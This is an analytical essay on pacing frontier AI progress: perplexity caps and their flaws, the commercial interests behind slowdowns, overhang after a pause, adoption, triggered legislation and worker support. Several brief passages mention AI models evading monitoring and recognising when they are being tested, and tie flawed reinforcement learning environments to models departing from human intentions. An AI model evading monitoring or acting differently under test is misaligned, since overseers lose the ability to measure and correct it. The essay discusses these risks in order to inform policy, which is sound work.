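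Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI admits that the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

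Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining that a limit based on loss would not be enough, because pre-training loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notices the same problem over a longer period, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Time horizons had already grown about 40-fold by GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2.

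Perplexity figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model encodes "overhang" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another encodes it as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Measuring loss per character instead of per token fixes this, though differences in training data remain.

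Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example. A model that can never write the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be brilliant. Real cheating would be less obvious, but evaluators inside the company might catch it by examining the model's training, so a perplexity limit probably requires such evaluators first.

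The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. On this view, the limit could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

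Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Progress without improvement in perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve their rate of progress, and it might slow them less because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more money and staff into everything else. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, but notes that halving the rate could still be better than doing nothing.

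Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete measure. Kaplan has now suggested tracking three things alongside loss: overall capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they bring back the problems of worn-out tests and of models that recognise when they are being tested. Perplexity is at least hard for a model to manipulate on its own, because it is measured on the raw model before it is trained to pursue goals. A limit that used both kinds of measure would be harder to evade than a limit that used only one, because a company that inflated its loss would still have to explain a high capability score.

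### Whose interests a slowdown serves

The companies proposing these limits would also benefit from some of them. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that safety concerns do motivate pacing, but argues that pacing would also solve several of the companies' business problems. Models have improved so fast that overhangs have formed around them, and slower improvement would reduce those overhangs.

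Thompson uses harnesses as one example. He had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be unusually profitable because customers needed a model and a harness designed to work together. He became less sure after building a harness himself and hearing from Microsoft's chief executive that the company now runs several developers' models in a single harness of its own. A developer whose models can run in another company's harness could use a year of slower progress to build products that customers would find hard to leave.

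A slowdown that helped OpenAI sell more subscriptions could still prevent a disaster, but the commercial benefit gives legislators a reason to look closely at how a slowdown is designed. A rule that held every company to the same rate of improvement would keep the current leaders ahead, while a limit on how capable any model may be would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering, and that Anthropic already did the testing he wanted governments to require. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, whose presence the government requires and can enforce with severe fines.

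Pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

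Amodei's November essay, published ten weeks after Karpf's article, answers part of this. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and asked for rules that a government could enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further points that would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These proposals would give outsiders real power over the company, but they don't settle who pays the evaluators. Solving that would require the government to fund them, perhaps through a compulsory levy on all developers.

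### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

An older objection is that slowing down could make later progress more sudden. Chips and methods would accumulate during a pause, and when it ended someone would use them all at once.

Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, and governments ban runs larger than the current largest for two years. If chipmakers keep producing and companies keep buying chips, the first run after the ban could be 16 times the size of the last one before it. People would not have had the chance to learn what to expect from an intermediate model trained with four times the computation.

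The larger run would be no larger than the one companies would have started on that date without a pause. The jump would only bring progress back to its old trend, and society would have had two more years to prepare. Critics who say the pause would make things worse have to show that experience with the models companies skipped would have prepared society better than those two years. That might be true if people can learn about a danger only by living with a weaker version of it. It is less plausible if researchers can learn what they need from existing models, as Amodei believes.

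The jump will also be smaller if the inputs accumulate more slowly. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. If the available computing power only doubled each year during the ban, the first run afterwards would be four times as large as the last one before it, rather than 16 times. But companies also need chips to run the models they sell, and Thompson thinks that agents use so many tokens that the industry needs all the computing power it is building. Customer demand could keep the stock of chips growing through a long pause. Methods would probably also keep improving, since researchers can test many ideas on small models that a ban on large runs would not cover.

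Finally, the objection holds only if the ban is lifted quickly, which is the condition governments can most easily control. They could allow each new training run to be at most twice as large as the previous record, with six months between increases. Reaching a run 16 times as large would then take 18 months from the end of the ban. This would be politically difficult, because companies with idle chips would press for a faster exit.

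There is little historical support for a large jump. In 2023, Heninger at AI Impacts searched for other technologies in which progress had stopped and then leapt back to its old trend, and found no convincing example. This weakens the idea that such jumps are a general rule, but it doesn't rule one out for AI, because few technologies have depended so heavily on an input that kept getting cheaper and more plentiful while progress was on hold.

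Some current proposals are more open to this objection than others. Amodei's fifth principle would limit the rate of progress, so the restriction would not end on a single day. Altman and Brockman's thresholds would work more like a series of short pauses. If a limit stayed in place for a year and then loosened, several companies might have enough chips to reach the new limit almost immediately, so frequent small increases would be safer than rare large ones. The worst rule would delay releases but not training, because companies would keep building stronger models for their own use and the public would eventually get several generations of progress at once.

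### Putting the tools to use sooner

OpenAI's other remedy is faster adoption of AI. Osborne argues that a few countries will otherwise pull ahead, and that the rest may find it hard to reverse the damage. The company's programme for governments offers partnerships in education, health, cybersecurity and disaster response. Its first education partners include Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. They are to get access to AI tools, training for teachers and students, and large-scale research into how AI affects learning.

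Wider use can also teach society what AI systems do. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra restates Narayanan's argument that developers can't find and fix the failures of products such as travel-booking agents until those products are used in real conditions. If an education ministry keeps AI out of schools until it fully understands the effects, it may never get the evidence it needs to understand them.

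The worry is that exposure grows before understanding does, as it did at the hypothetical insurer that moved all its simple claims to an AI agent. Whether this happens depends largely on the order in which people adopt the tools. Suppose an AI tutor teaches something harmful in one lesson out of 2,000. A trial of 3,000 lessons would have a 78% chance of including at least one harmful lesson. A country that introduced the tutor everywhere, with a million lessons a week, would certainly encounter the problem, but about 500 times a week. A small trial therefore gives most of the knowledge with a tiny fraction of the exposure, as long as someone records and examines the failures. Unlike counts of the tokens pupils use, the research in OpenAI's school partnerships could serve this purpose if the results are published before the tools reach every classroom.

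Some people who want rapid progress also support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up their position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Whether this is true depends on how much delay setbacks cause. Suppose hurried development has a 30% chance of leading to a disaster, and a disaster would bring a 24-month ban. The expected delay is 7.2 months. If pacing adds four months but lowers the chance to 10%, the expected delay from a ban falls to 2.4 months, for a total of 6.4, so pacing is slightly faster. If pacing added six months, the total would be 8.4, and someone who cared only about speed would oppose it.

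The setbacks of 2026 were much shorter than 24 months. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Setbacks that short would not by themselves persuade an accelerationist to give up much speed. The accelerationist case for pacing rests on the possibility of a much worse accident, which also worries supporters of pacing who have no interest in speed.

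### Preparing institutions in advance

Institutions can react faster if they do the slow work before they need the result. In his June essay, Amodei recommended designing rules for the dangers that are already appearing, while preparing to strengthen those rules quickly as new dangers emerge. A legislature could do this by passing a triggered rule now that takes effect only when a measured condition is met. For example, the rule might require a developer to withhold a model from the public for 90 days once the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. The legislative process, which took 21 months for New York's law, would then be finished before the dangerous model existed.

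Someone still has to notice that a model has met the rule's condition. If testers use a poor harness or too small a token budget, the rule may take effect a year late. A safety buffer below the danger point therefore matters more for an automatic rule than for one that officials apply at their discretion. If the trigger were too sensitive, the rule would keep restricting harmless models and lose support, and legislators might repeal it shortly before it was needed.

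Amodei's June proposal shows how hard it is to choose the condition. The mandatory tests he wanted would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If a federal law had used California's threshold, the tests would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, as Kaplan's statement showed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some alternatives. The company has begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. A rule could, for instance, require a waiting period once AI did more than a certain share of the research. Outsiders would have to verify the figure, and companies could argue about what counts as research, but the condition would be tied to the acceleration that most worries Amodei.

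Preparation can also speed up institutions that are holding back useful applications. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval processes. Amodei suggests that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept an AI prediction of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal experiments. They could then start using such predictions as soon as the predictions met that standard. If the predictions never met it, the regulators would have lost only the time spent writing it.

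Better statistics would help labour ministries in a similar way. Amodei points out that governments have data that companies lack, and could use it to track job losses caused by AI. Publishing employment by age and occupation every month from payroll tax records might be the most useful change. In the American payroll data, the employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year until mid-2025. A ministry using figures 14 months old would have underestimated the gap by about 6.5 points, while a ministry using figures two months old would have underestimated it by less than one point.

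Governments can also prepare support for workers before AI displaces them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts and a larger safety net. If wage insurance paid half of lost salary for two years, a worker whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. Covering a million such workers would cost $7.5 billion a year. If AI displaced very few workers, it would lead to few claims.

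However, this mostly helps people who already have jobs. Much of the evidence so far concerns young people whom employers never hired, and they have no earlier salary to insure. Amodei's proposed tax incentive for employers who avoid layoffs wouldn't help them either. A subsidy for first jobs would address this problem better. In the earlier example, the firm's trainee took three years to pay for herself, and a $15,000 subsidy would cut that to two. That could persuade a manager to hire even if they expect AI to take over the job by then.

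Such subsidies would also pay for some hiring that would have happened anyway. Amodei thinks governments should accept this kind of inefficiency because AI is likely to raise productivity enough to offset it. That depends on whether the gains appear where governments can tax them. If they don't, governments will have less money for support, though they may also have less displacement to pay for. If job losses are large and permanent, he suggests a universal basic income or universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share in the economy's growth.

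### How the remedies affect the five gaps

A remedy for one gap can make another worse, and some useful measures do not close any of them:

| Remedy | Gaps it should narrow | Gaps it may widen |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of frontier capabilities | Adoption, legibility and governance, if people use the time | Release, if companies keep training but hold models back |
| A limit on perplexity | Governance | Elicitation, if companies turn to improvements that the limit doesn't count |
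| Faster adoption | Adoption, and some of the elicitation gap as users find new abilities | Legibility and governance |
| Embedded evaluators | Legibility, mainly for the evaluators | None directly |
| Triggered rules | Governance | Release, when a rule keeps a model from the public |
| Monthly employment statistics | Legibility, for labour ministries | None directly |
| Wage insurance and hiring subsidies | None directly | Adoption, if keeping staff becomes cheaper than automating |

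Wage insurance reduces the harm from a shock but doesn't slow it or make it easier to foresee. Hiring subsidies may slow automation a little, which could be worth accepting to keep a supply of trained people.

Slowing the models helps institutions catch up only if they keep working in the meantime. If the models were delayed by 12 months and a legislature started a bill 12 months later, the law would arrive no earlier relative to the models. Legislators may well relax once companies have promised to slow down. A law could guard against this by letting a developer pass the next capability limit only after a regulator has tested the current models and published the results. The regulator would also need a deadline, because otherwise it could stop progress indefinitely by not finishing its report.
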